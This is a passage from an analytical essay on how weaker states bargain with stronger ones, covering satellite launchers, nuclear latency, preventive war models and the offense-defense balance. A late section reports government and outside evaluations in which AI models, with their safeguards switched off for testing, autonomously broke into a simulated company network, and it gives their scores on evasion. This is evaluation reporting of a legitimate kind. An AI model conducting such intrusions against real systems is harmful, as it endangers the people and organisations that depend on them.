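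The prospect of a European rival softened American policy for a time. NASA officials warned that strict controls would push Europeans into building a competing system, and President Johnson loosened the rules slightly in 1967. Under a new Intelsat agreement in 1971, Comsat lost its veto and members could set up regional networks. But the US government, under pressure from Comsat and the aerospace industry, soon took back part of this concession, saying it would launch a regional satellite only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members approved.

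Europe's own rocket failed in 1971, so France and West Germany had to accept American terms for launching their two Symphonie satellites. NASA launched them in 1974 and 1975 on condition that nobody used them commercially, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. By then, ten European countries had agreed to build the rocket that became Ariane. The American conditions were probably only part of the reason, though ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, the manufacturer's account, credits them with starting the programme. European governments had been trying to build a launcher since the early 1960s, and the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* lists improving Europe's position in aerospace as a primary motive for Symphonie itself. The conditions made it easier for France to persuade its partners.

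Those partners had already agreed in 1971 to prefer European rockets if they cost at most 25 percent more than comparable foreign ones. If the United States refused to launch a satellite, they would pay whatever a European launch cost.

Ariane first flew in 1979, and by 1984 it was launching satellites for Intelsat. AP's *Shuttle 'unfair' to Europeans* (1984) reported European complaints that the American government subsidised launches on the Space Shuttle. The argument had moved from whether the United States would launch a satellite to how much it would charge. It is hard to say how much Ariane changed American behaviour, since NASA wanted customers for the Shuttle anyway. President Ronald Reagan took the Shuttle out of most commercial launches in 1986, but only after *Challenger* exploded. Ariane's clearest effect was that European governments no longer needed American permission to launch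 satellites.

### Satellite navigation

The European Union planned Galileo as an alternative to the American navigation system GPS. The United States supplied GPS free to anyone with a receiver, but its military controlled the satellites and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Washington could not stop Galileo by refusing to launch it, because Europe had its own rockets.

The United States tried to persuade the EU not to build Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO defence ministers to object to the plan. The main military worry was that Galileo's encrypted signal would overlap with a new one for American forces, so the United States couldn't jam Galileo in a war without also jamming its own signal. The EU approved the project anyway in March 2002.

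The United States and Europe settled the dispute in a June 2004 agreement. Europe moved its encrypted signal away from the American one, and both agreed to broadcast a common civilian signal so that one receiver could use both systems. They also promised not to use their systems to discriminate against each other's companies. The United States had gone from opposing Galileo to planning future GPS satellites to work with it, and without a credible European project it would have had no reason to negotiate. But Europe made the larger change to its design, and the United States kept the ability to deny Galileo to an enemy on the battlefield.

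President Bill Clinton switched off the deliberate errors in GPS in May 2000, the year after the European Commission proposed Galileo. Galileo, which people sometimes credit with the change, may have hastened the decision but was not the original reason for it. An American policy of 1996 had already promised to end the errors within ten years, and the military had since found ways to deny accurate signals in a chosen region.

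### What separated the outcomes

Fear that others would follow does not explain why some hegemons used force and others did not. Khrushchev sent an army into Hungary, worried about how retreat would look. American officials did not use force against New Zealand, though they too worried about the example it was setting.

Geography explains more. The Soviet Union could reach Hungary by land and already had troops there, whereas reaching Albania would have meant crossing Yugoslavia or sending a fleet into the Mediterranean. Naxos and Thasos were islands, which would have protected them from most enemies but not from the strongest navy in the Aegean. Geography also affected what an alliance lost when a member left. France lay between the Atlantic and West Germany, so after 1966 it continued to shield its allies' rear while they shielded it.

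A rival hegemon helped departing allies only when it was able and willing to act. China replaced much of the Soviet aid that Albania lost, while Sparta promised to help Thasos but did not. A rival can also make exit more dangerous. Soviet leaders thought Hungary would pass to the West if they let it go, whereas the United States did not face a similar risk with France, which was not going to join the Warsaw Pact.

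Domestic politics had a smaller but visible effect. If Acheson had been in charge, France might have faced serious retaliation, and Comsat's lobbying helped make the launch terms stricter. The United States did not come close to using force in any of these disputes, perhaps because it had less at stake or because its leaders and voters would not have accepted attacking a democratic ally. There is not enough evidence in these cases to distinguish between those explanations.

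These cases also cannot show how often hegemons tolerate exit. They are well known and were chosen for their contrast, so three tolerated departures and three suppressed ones do not mean that a departing ally has an even chance of being allowed to leave. They leave out allies that wanted to leave but did not dare to try, and hegemons that offered better terms before any ally threatened to go.

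## When a threat to arm wins concessions and when it invites attack

Ariane and Galileo gave European governments alternatives but, unlike weapons, did little to change who would win a war. Once a weaker state has armed, it can refuse demands it previously accepted, so a stronger state has a reason to act before then. The stronger state can attack, or it can offer the weaker state concessions if it agrees not to arm. It can also do nothing if it doubts that the weaker state would bear the expense of arming.

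### Why states fight when they could bargain

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 60 from a war and the weaker state 20, so both would do better with any division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80. Fearon set out to explain why states sometimes fight anyway.

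One of his explanations was private information. Each side knows more than the other about its own army and its willingness to fight, and each has a reason to exaggerate. If the weaker state secretly has a 50 percent chance of winning, it can expect 40 from a war and will reject an offer of 30, but the stronger state may think the refusal is a bluff.

His other main explanation was the commitment problem, and Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power make it so dangerous. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for five years, the winner of a war would get all of it, and fighting costs each side 10 a year. The stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning this year, but only a 30 percent chance from next year. If it attacks now, it can expect 60 a year, or 300 in total. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. From next year the other state could expect 60 a year by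 fighting and will not accept less, which leaves the declining state 40 a year. Waiting therefore yields at most 260 in total, so the declining state attacks. The rising state would be willing to promise it more than 40 a year, but would have no reason to keep the promise.

If the same decline happened in steps of 10 percentage points a year, the two states could avoid war. The rising state could hand over 100 in the first year, then 80, 60, 40 and 20, each year giving just enough to make waiting as good as attacking for the declining state. The risk of war comes from how far power shifts before the two sides can adjust their bargain.

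*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence. It predicts that both problems, especially the commitment problem, will create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Sabotaging a rival's AI project would be a milder way to stop the same shift in power.

In the five-year example, power shifts whatever the two states do. But as Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns*, most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. A state that could arm may therefore be able to win concessions in exchange for not arming.

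### What a state can charge for not arming

In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019), the political scientist William Spaniel studies deals in which one state makes concessions and the other does not build nuclear weapons. He finds that the weaker state does not arm and gets no concessions if the stronger state would attack to prevent arming, or if arming costs too much. Between these extremes, the stronger state offers concessions immediately and the weaker state accepts them.

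A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the limits. Two states divide benefits worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period at d = 0.9 times the present one. The weaker state would win a war with probability p = 0.1 if unarmed and q = 0.3 if armed. A war reduces the weaker state's benefits by w = 0.1 in every period afterwards and the stronger state's by c. Arming takes one period and reduces the weaker state's benefits once, by k. The stronger state can see the weaker one arming and attack before it finishes.

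Unarmed, the weaker state could expect p − w = 0 from a war, so the stronger state need not offer it anything. Armed, it could expect q − w = 0.2 and would get that much in every period. Arming is worth the cost if

d(q − p)/(1 − d) > k.

The left side is the present value of all future gains from arming, which is 1.8 here. If arming costs more than that, the threat to arm is not credible.

Now suppose the stronger state has offered nothing and the weaker state starts to arm. An immediate attack pays for the stronger state if

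dq − p > c + dw.

With these numbers, the condition holds when c is below 0.08. Letting the weaker state arm is worth a total of 8.2 to the stronger state. Attacking is worth 8.0 if c is 0.10 and 8.8 if c is 0.02. In the second case, the threat to attack is credible, so the weaker state does not arm.

Where arming is worthwhile and attack is not, the weaker state can get

q − w − k(1 − d)/d

in every period. If k is 0.9, that comes to 0.10. The weaker state is then no better off arming, because the extra 0.10 it would gain in each later period is worth exactly the 0.9 it would have to spend. The stronger state keeps 0.90 a period, worth 9.0 in total, which is better than the 8.2 it would have if it stopped paying and the weaker state armed. Neither needs to trust the other, since the weaker state can still start building if the payments stop.

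| Cost of war to the stronger state (c) | Cost of arming (k) | What the stronger state does | Weaker state gets each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | Pays | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 1.35 | Pays less | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | Ignores the threat | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | Would attack if the weaker state armed | 0 |

*Illustration with invented numbers.*

In the last row, the weaker state would gain from anything that raised the stronger state's cost of war to 0.10, even if the weaker state's chance of winning stayed the same. Defensive investment can therefore be worthwhile because it makes a threat to arm safe to use. The third row probably describes many countries that talk about training their own frontier model, if training would cost them more than the model would be worth to them.

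Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, notes that a state can benefit when its nuclear option becomes more expensive. If k were 0.09 in the example, with c at 0.10, the weaker state would demand 0.19 a period to stay unarmed. The stronger state would refuse, because it would do slightly better by keeping everything for one period while the weaker state armed. The weaker state would end up with a total of 1.71 after paying for its weapons. If k were 0.20, the weaker state would demand about 0.18 a period, the stronger state would agree, and the weaker state would get 1.78. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about the model, adds that a state that can arm too cheaply may give its rival a reason to attack.

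Deals can fail if the weaker state expects to lose its ability to arm. Spaniel explains that the stronger state would like to promise continued concessions but would stop making them once the threat was gone. Libya gave up its enrichment equipment in 2003 in return for sanctions relief, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. The rebellion had nothing to do with the nuclear deal, but Libya no longer had a weapons programme it could restart.

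### Hidden arming and mistaken wars

In this model the stronger state never attacks, because the weaker state can foresee an attack and avoids provoking one. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Spaniel's short summary, concludes that any explanation of the spread of nuclear weapons has to include why bargaining failed.

Debs and Monteiro argue that a threat to arm can invite attack because states can arm in secret. In their basic model, the weaker state decides whether to arm. The stronger state may miss the arming, but it never finds false evidence of it. If the stronger state is certain to detect arming, the threat of attack deters any arming that would provoke an attack. If arming could go undetected, the stronger state may attack without having found any evidence.

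For example, suppose arming would cost the weaker state 10 and transfer 40 from the stronger state to it. A preventive war would cost the stronger state 20 more than peace. If the chance of detection is 50 percent and the stronger state attacks only on evidence, the weaker state will always arm, because an even chance of gaining 40 is worth more than 10. But if it always arms, the stronger state should attack even without evidence. Neither can settle on a predictable policy, so each has to act with some probability. Debs and Monteiro's formulas then give these results:

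| Chance of detecting arming | Weaker state arms | War | Wars against a state that had not armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 72% | 42% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | – |

*Illustration with invented numbers, calculated from Debs and Monteiro's formulas.*

Better detection makes war less likely and mistaken wars rarer. Once detection reaches 75 percent, the weaker state no longer benefits from arming and the danger disappears. Below that level, however, better detection makes the weaker state more likely to arm, because the stronger state trusts a lack of evidence more and attacks less often when it has found nothing. A state that arms undetected is therefore safer.

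Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, give a similar warning with a different argument. In their model, a weapons programme progresses by chance, and a rival watches it and attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. The rival sometimes waits too long or attacks a programme that was not close to a bomb. They find that policies to delay programmes or improve monitoring can encourage states to seek weapons.

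Using concessions to keep a state from arming is also harder when that state could cheat. In a longer version of their model, Debs and Monteiro show that a deal can work only if the stronger state loses less each year through concessions than it would through a preventive war, with the war's losses spread over the years it would keep the other side disarmed. Generous concessions make war more tempting, since winning would end the need for them. If both sides are more patient, the weaker state may demand more than the stronger state will give.

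The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to end weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Iraq had destroyed its old stocks but could not convince its enemies of this, and it had sometimes obstructed the inspectors who might have confirmed it.

### How close to a bomb gives the most leverage

A state has nuclear latency if it could make a bomb but has not done so. The hardest step is getting the material, either by enriching uranium or by reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Only a few dozen states have ever built plants for either. In *Proliferation Persuasion*, a dissertation based on archives and interviews, Volpe (2015) argues that many of them paused there because they could use the threat to continue as a bargaining tool.

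Volpe finds that a state has most leverage soon after it acquires the technology to make fuel for a nuclear bomb. Before then, few will believe that it can build one. Afterwards, each further step strengthens its threat but makes its promise of restraint harder to believe. A state with one small enrichment plant can back that promise by letting inspectors watch the plant. A state with thousands of centrifuges and a stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium could break its promise within weeks, so it would have to dismantle much of what it has built to be believed. People and institutions that depend on the programme will also resist giving it up.

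In the 1960s, Japan hinted that it might build nuclear weapons while it was asking the United States to return Okinawa, which American forces had held since the Second World War. It got the island back in 1972. Italy used a similar hint to ask for more military aid. By 1975 the CIA was predicting that more states would exploit their ability to build a bomb, perhaps as much as they would exploit actual weapons.

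North Korea tried bargaining at two levels of latency. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactor programme in return for energy supplies under the Agreed Framework. By 2007 it had tested a bomb, and Volpe describes it as reluctant to make its promise convincing by disabling its programme. The comparison supports the theory, but the threat of force also differed between the two cases. William Perry, the US defence secretary during the 1994 crisis, later said that Washington had been prepared to risk war to stop the programme. After 2006, North Korea might have answered an attack with nuclear weapons.

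Volpe allows that a state with an advanced programme can still get a deal if it makes major concessions first and accepts modest rewards, as Iran did. In Spaniel's model, by contrast, the stronger state need not worry about secret cheating. A state that has already covered most of the cost of arming can therefore ask for more, until its demands become too large to meet.

### When the stronger state is an ally

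Britain could arm without much fear of attack. Its scientists had helped the United States build the first atomic bombs, but in August 1946 the McMahon Act stopped Americans from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country. British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann calls it "unthinkable" that the United States would have bombed British nuclear facilities to delay the program.

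Under Spaniel's model, we would expect the United States to offer Britain concessions in return for not building a bomb. The two governments discussed combining their programmes in 1949, with most production in the United States, but the talks collapsed in early 1950 after the British physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress relaxed the legal limits on nuclear cooperation, and the two countries agreed to exchange information on weapons design.

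The new law allowed such exchanges only with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own. Britain therefore got its main concession by building weapons, after its ability to build them had earned it little. Arming was probably not the only reason for the change. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American leaders became much keener to pool scientific work with their allies.

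South Korea and Taiwan depended more on American protection. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Washington threatened to withhold finance for South Korea's civilian reactors and warned that the wider alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. Duck of Minerva lists this case among the successful deals of the kind Spaniel describes, and most of the American troops stayed. But much of what South Korea received was protection it already had and might otherwise have lost.

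Taiwan started work on a nuclear bomb in the 1960s, after China tested one. In the 1970s, the United States pressed it to stop reprocessing work. In 1988, a senior nuclear official, Chang Hsien-yi, defected with evidence that the programme had continued, and the United States pressed Taiwan to shut down its largest research reactor. Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, so here too Washington could threaten to cut off both.

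A protector can therefore threaten exit too. For South Korea, arming meant possibly losing an ally as well as paying for the plant. That risk raises k and lowers what a dependent ally can demand. Japan's success over Okinawa shows that a dependent ally can still win concessions, although the United States also had other reasons to keep Japan friendly.

### Iraq and Iran

By Fuhrmann's count, states have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, and all of the targets were non-democracies. Attack was more likely when the attacker and target had fought wars before, or when the target's programme relied on one vulnerable site.

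Iraq met both conditions in 1981. It had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and its nuclear programme centred on Osiraq, a research reactor supplied by France. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in a single raid that killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq would otherwise have produced several bombs and destroyed Israel. In the model's terms, Israel expected a large shift in power towards Iraq and few losses from attacking.

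Osiraq was officially a civilian reactor, and international inspectors had access to it. The Iraqi government may have thought that this would protect the reactor, or that Israel would not risk the diplomatic damage of attacking it. Israel's raid led Iraq to hide its later nuclear work. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it did not know they existed. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made the government more determined to build one.

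States have often decided against an attack because they feared the consequences. President John F. Kennedy seriously considered destroying China's nuclear plants in the early 1960s, and the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that American officials thought the military consequences of striking China would be too severe, and that Indian officials feared international condemnation.

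Fuhrmann expected an attack on Iran to be less likely to succeed than the raid on Osiraq, because Iran had several well-protected sites. He also warned that Iran might retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent normally used in weapons. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to that 60 percent level.

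The United States and Iran were negotiating a new agreement when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. American bombers joined on 22 June and struck three nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Iran had more latency than ever and was attacked rather than given concessions, as Volpe's argument would suggest. But attacking Iran had also become easier, because in 2024 Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and destroyed many of Iran's air defences. That fall in c would make an attack more attractive even if Iran's promises had been as believable as before, so the case is consistent with both explanations.

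Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors after the strikes, and the inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to its enriched uranium. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning suggests that this makes another war more likely, because an attacker that cannot see what Iran is doing has less reason to be reassured by a lack of evidence of weapons work.

### The American nuclear monopoly

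The clearest opportunity for preventive war came between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. President Harry Truman knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them, and in June 1946 he wrote himself a note about stockpiling atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. Yet he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme.

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models a state deciding whether to attack a rival that may acquire a new weapon. The decision depends on how likely the rival is to acquire the weapon soon, how much that would change the balance of power, and how long the change would last. A large shift that seems many years away does not justify an immediate war, because the state can keep its advantage in the meantime and attack later. According to the paper, Truman's government expected to have more time before the Soviet Union acquired a nuclear bomb.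 In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, emphasizes war exhaustion more. After the Second World War, Americans were unwilling to fight another large war, so a threat to attack the Soviet Union was not credible. Soviet leaders expected this reluctance to fade. If they had accepted concessions in return for not building a bomb, the United States could have withdrawn them once it was ready to fight again. The Soviets therefore armed during the limited period when it was safe to do so, while their country was still rebuilding from the war.

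The two accounts are compatible, since one mainly explains why Washington waited and the other why Moscow hurried. They differ on whether better intelligence could have led to an American attack. It could have if the mistaken forecast mattered most, but if exhaustion mattered most, the United States would probably have held back even if it had known the date of the test.

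## How much protection a weaker party can buy

Fortifications, air defences and software patches protect a country by making an attack fail, whereas nuclear weapons deter one by threatening retaliation. Most of these defences are less likely than nuclear weapons to provoke a preventive war, because they are of little use for attacking another country. The protection a country gets for its money depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to withstand a given amount spent on attack.

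The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), split the idea into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait. Technology and geography affect both answers. In the First World War, for example, barbed wire and machine guns made attacking far harder than generals had expected.

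Jervis's main subject was the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. The dilemma is milder when defence is cheaper than attack, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes that distinction hard to draw, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for an intruder.

### Measuring the balance

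Critics object that nobody can measure the offence-defence balance for a whole arsenal. An army can use the same tank to invade or to counter-attack, so its budget does not divide obviously into attack and defence. The result of a war also depends on skill, terrain and allies. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, responded by defining the balance more narrowly, as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory relative to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. On this definition, Taiwan's balance with China across a strait may be very different from Ukraine's with Russia over land, even if all four armies use similar weapons.

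Other writers infer from death rates in war, which show no clear long-run trend, that the offense-defense balance rarely changes. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply, objects that deaths do not measure the balance. The objection is especially strong for coercion, since a country that gives in to a threat may lose a province without any of its soldiers dying.

### What a spending gap does

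Economists who study conflict use a contest function, which turns the two sides' spending into a chance of success. In a common version, the defender's chance is

r^g/(1 + r^g).

Here r is the ratio of defence spending to attack spending, multiplied by the defender's advantage, and g is how decisive superiority is. When g is low, the weaker side still wins fairly often. If the defender has a fivefold advantage, for example, each dollar of defence offsets five dollars of attack.

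| Attacker outspends defender by | Defender's chance, g = 1 | Defender's chance, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal spending) | 83% | 96% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 33% | 20% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.0025% |

When g is 1, doubling its budget raises a defender's chance of success from 33 to 50 percent if the gap is tenfold, but only from 0.5 to 1 percent if the gap is a thousandfold.

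These figures assume that the attacker spends that much. An attacker that wants something from its target has to weigh the prize against the expense. If the prize is worth 100 to the attacker and g is 1, a defender that spends 20 makes every attack unprofitable, however rich the attacker is. If g is 2, spending 10 is enough. A small country can therefore be fairly safe from a very rich one if it has little that the rich one wants.

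A lead in technology is more dangerous than a lead in wealth. If better AI lets the attacker do for 1 what used to cost 1,000, then when g is 1, a defender without similar AI would have to spend 20,000 to protect a prize worth 100 to the attacker. Few such prizes are worth 20,000 to their owner. How well weaker parties can protect themselves depends heavily on whether they can get comparable AI for defence.

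### The paradox of power

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1991 that the poorer side in a conflict often devotes a larger share of its resources to fighting, which makes the gap in military spending smaller than the gap in total resources. He called this the paradox of power. The poorer side may gain more by claiming part of what its rival produces than by adding to its own small output.

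In a simple version of his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. The two sides then share everything they produced in proportion to what each spent on fighting. If one side starts with 75 and the other with 25, both spend 25 on fighting, which is everything the poorer side has but only a third of what the richer side has. They share the remaining 50 equally.

Beyond a gap of three to one, the poorer side has nothing left to divert to fighting and the richer side pulls ahead. If they start with 99 and 1, the richer side spends 9 on fighting and the poorer side gets a tenth of the remaining 90, still a much better ratio than the 99 to 1 it started with. But if superiority is more decisive, with g at 2, the richer side spends less than 6 and the poorer side gets only about 3 percent.

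The paradox also depends on the richer side giving up production to fight, because in Hirshleifer's model any resources it puts into weapons can't be used to produce goods. A dominant actor that could switch the same AI systems between industry and war would give up less by staying armed. The poorer side might also be unable to devote everything to defence, because it has to feed its citizens.

### When both sides invest more

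The contest function gives the same result if both sides double their budgets. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this is often wrong. A wall along half a border stops few attackers, because they can go around it, but a wall twice as long may keep them out altogether. France did not extend its Maginot Line fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

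They find a similar pattern in software. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have

A × (100 − D)/100

usable flaws, where neither A nor D can exceed 100.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an attacker making equal effort | Usable flaws for an attacker making ten times the effort |
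|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

*Illustration with invented numbers, calculated from Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula and rounded.*

When both sides invest equally, more investment helps the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. An attacker that invests ten times as much starts with a huge advantage, but the number of flaws is finite. A defender that has found nearly all of them is nearly safe from any attacker, so the gap between the two sides hardly matters at high levels of investment.

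The model leaves out the new flaws that developers add whenever they write code. A defender has to find flaws faster than they appear, and its users have to install the fixes. But the model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this would favour the defender.

Their model of a ground invasion gives a similar result because only so many troops can fight in one place. Suppose a front has ten points of attack, each with room for one division, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to break through. Five divisions spread evenly along the front would stop an army of any size. However, the model covers only one round of fighting, and a real dominant actor could keep sending fresh divisions.

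Missile defence probably never reaches this point. If each interceptor has an even chance of a hit and the defender fires two at every missile, a quarter of the missiles get through, which is 25 out of 100 or 250 out of 1,000. A defender cannot add interceptors without limit, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and coordinate, but they call this far from certain.

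The period before defences catch up could be expensive. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then need large forces to deter each other. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely and still bad for the loser, but it tends to be quick and inexpensive.

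### AI models as attackers

Most of the direct evidence on how AI affects the balance between attack and defense comes from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke into the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network that did have a planted way in.

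The cost of attack is falling quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median successful run on the test took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. A British minister told Sky News that the government had not expected any model to solve the test until 2027, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026).

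But the network had no security team. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection or done lasting damage. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the models' public versions. Even so, it described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than they showed.

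The missing security team may matter a lot. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 100 percent of individual network attack tasks, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100 percent to Sol's 85 in finding and exploiting flaws, but 52 percent to Sol's 51 in evasion. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though it concluded that the model could endanger real systems. A defender that watches its network closely may therefore have an advantage that Zero Energy could not measure.

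Breaking into a company is also much easier than disabling a country. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that Russia has failed to shut down Ukrainian society with cyberattacks despite a strong motive to do so. He argues that even a far more intelligent attacker would have no reliable way into systems with no connection to outside networks. Such systems can still be breached, as when Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, got into an isolated plant, probably on a USB stick.

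Weisiger expects similar limits on the battlefield. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. An AI leader would also have to keep replacing the equipment its enemy destroyed. He concedes that armies unprepared for modern war would fall further behind. His argument is therefore most reassuring for countries that already have capable armed forces, but many of the countries a dominant actor might coerce lack them.

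### The race to fix flaws

Defenders are using AI to find flaws too. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender eventually becomes safe by finding and fixing flaws in this way. But nobody knows how many flaws remain, so a record number of fixes could mean that the work is nearly finished or has barely begun.

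Attackers were slower to respond than many officials had feared. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record patching without a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers often combined widely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Ordinary precautions, such as installing updates promptly, would probably have stopped many of the attacks.

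Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers will keep an advantage for some time. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works and loses little from a failed attempt. A defender's AI has no such signal, and it works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each risky step, which slows the defence. This would reduce the defender's advantage in the contest function even if both sides had the same model.

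Weaker parties do benefit considerably from this race in one way, because a fix protects everyone who installs it, whoever paid to find the flaw. A small country that runs Linux, for example, gains from the work of the largest technology companies. But far fewer people look for flaws in software that only one country uses, such as a tax system or the controls of an old power station. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together, and one way they could do so is to search for such flaws jointly.

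AI developers decide who can use their best models for this work. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions on cyber work only to approved security users. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it judges higher risk. Such rules make misuse harder, but they let a company in one country choose which foreign banks and ministries can search for their own flaws first. The arrangement works against criminals but offers much less protection against the company or its government, which could withdraw access, as US allies found in 2026.

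### Shared defences or central control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 that developers should speed up technologies that favour defence, particularly those that people can use without relying on a central authority. Supporters call this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It includes secure software, faster vaccine development and better indoor air filtering. Such protection appeals to weaker parties because a dominant actor cannot easily take it away.

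Supporters also expect to have time to prepare, because a new capability usually appears first in a few frontier models and spreads later, as other developers learn to reproduce it cheaply. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this interval an adaptation buffer. Defenders could use it to fix the flaws that GPT-6.2 Astra can find, before criminals have an equally good open-weight model.

Critics reply that decentralised defence is unworkable because attacks are cheap. A defender has to prepare for every kind of attack, since an attacker needs only one that works. Releasing two pathogens at once might cost little more than releasing one, but preparing for several simultaneous pandemics would be very expensive. If advanced AI lets small groups make even one such weapon that has no affordable defence, wide access to that AI puts everyone at risk. Some critics conclude that one or two governments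 should control the most powerful AI and stop everyone else from building it.

The cyber evidence gives d/acc some support, since a program has a finite number of flaws and anyone can copy a fix at almost no cost. This reasoning does not apply to pathogens, because a vaccine takes time to make and distribute, and a new pathogen could spread in the meantime.

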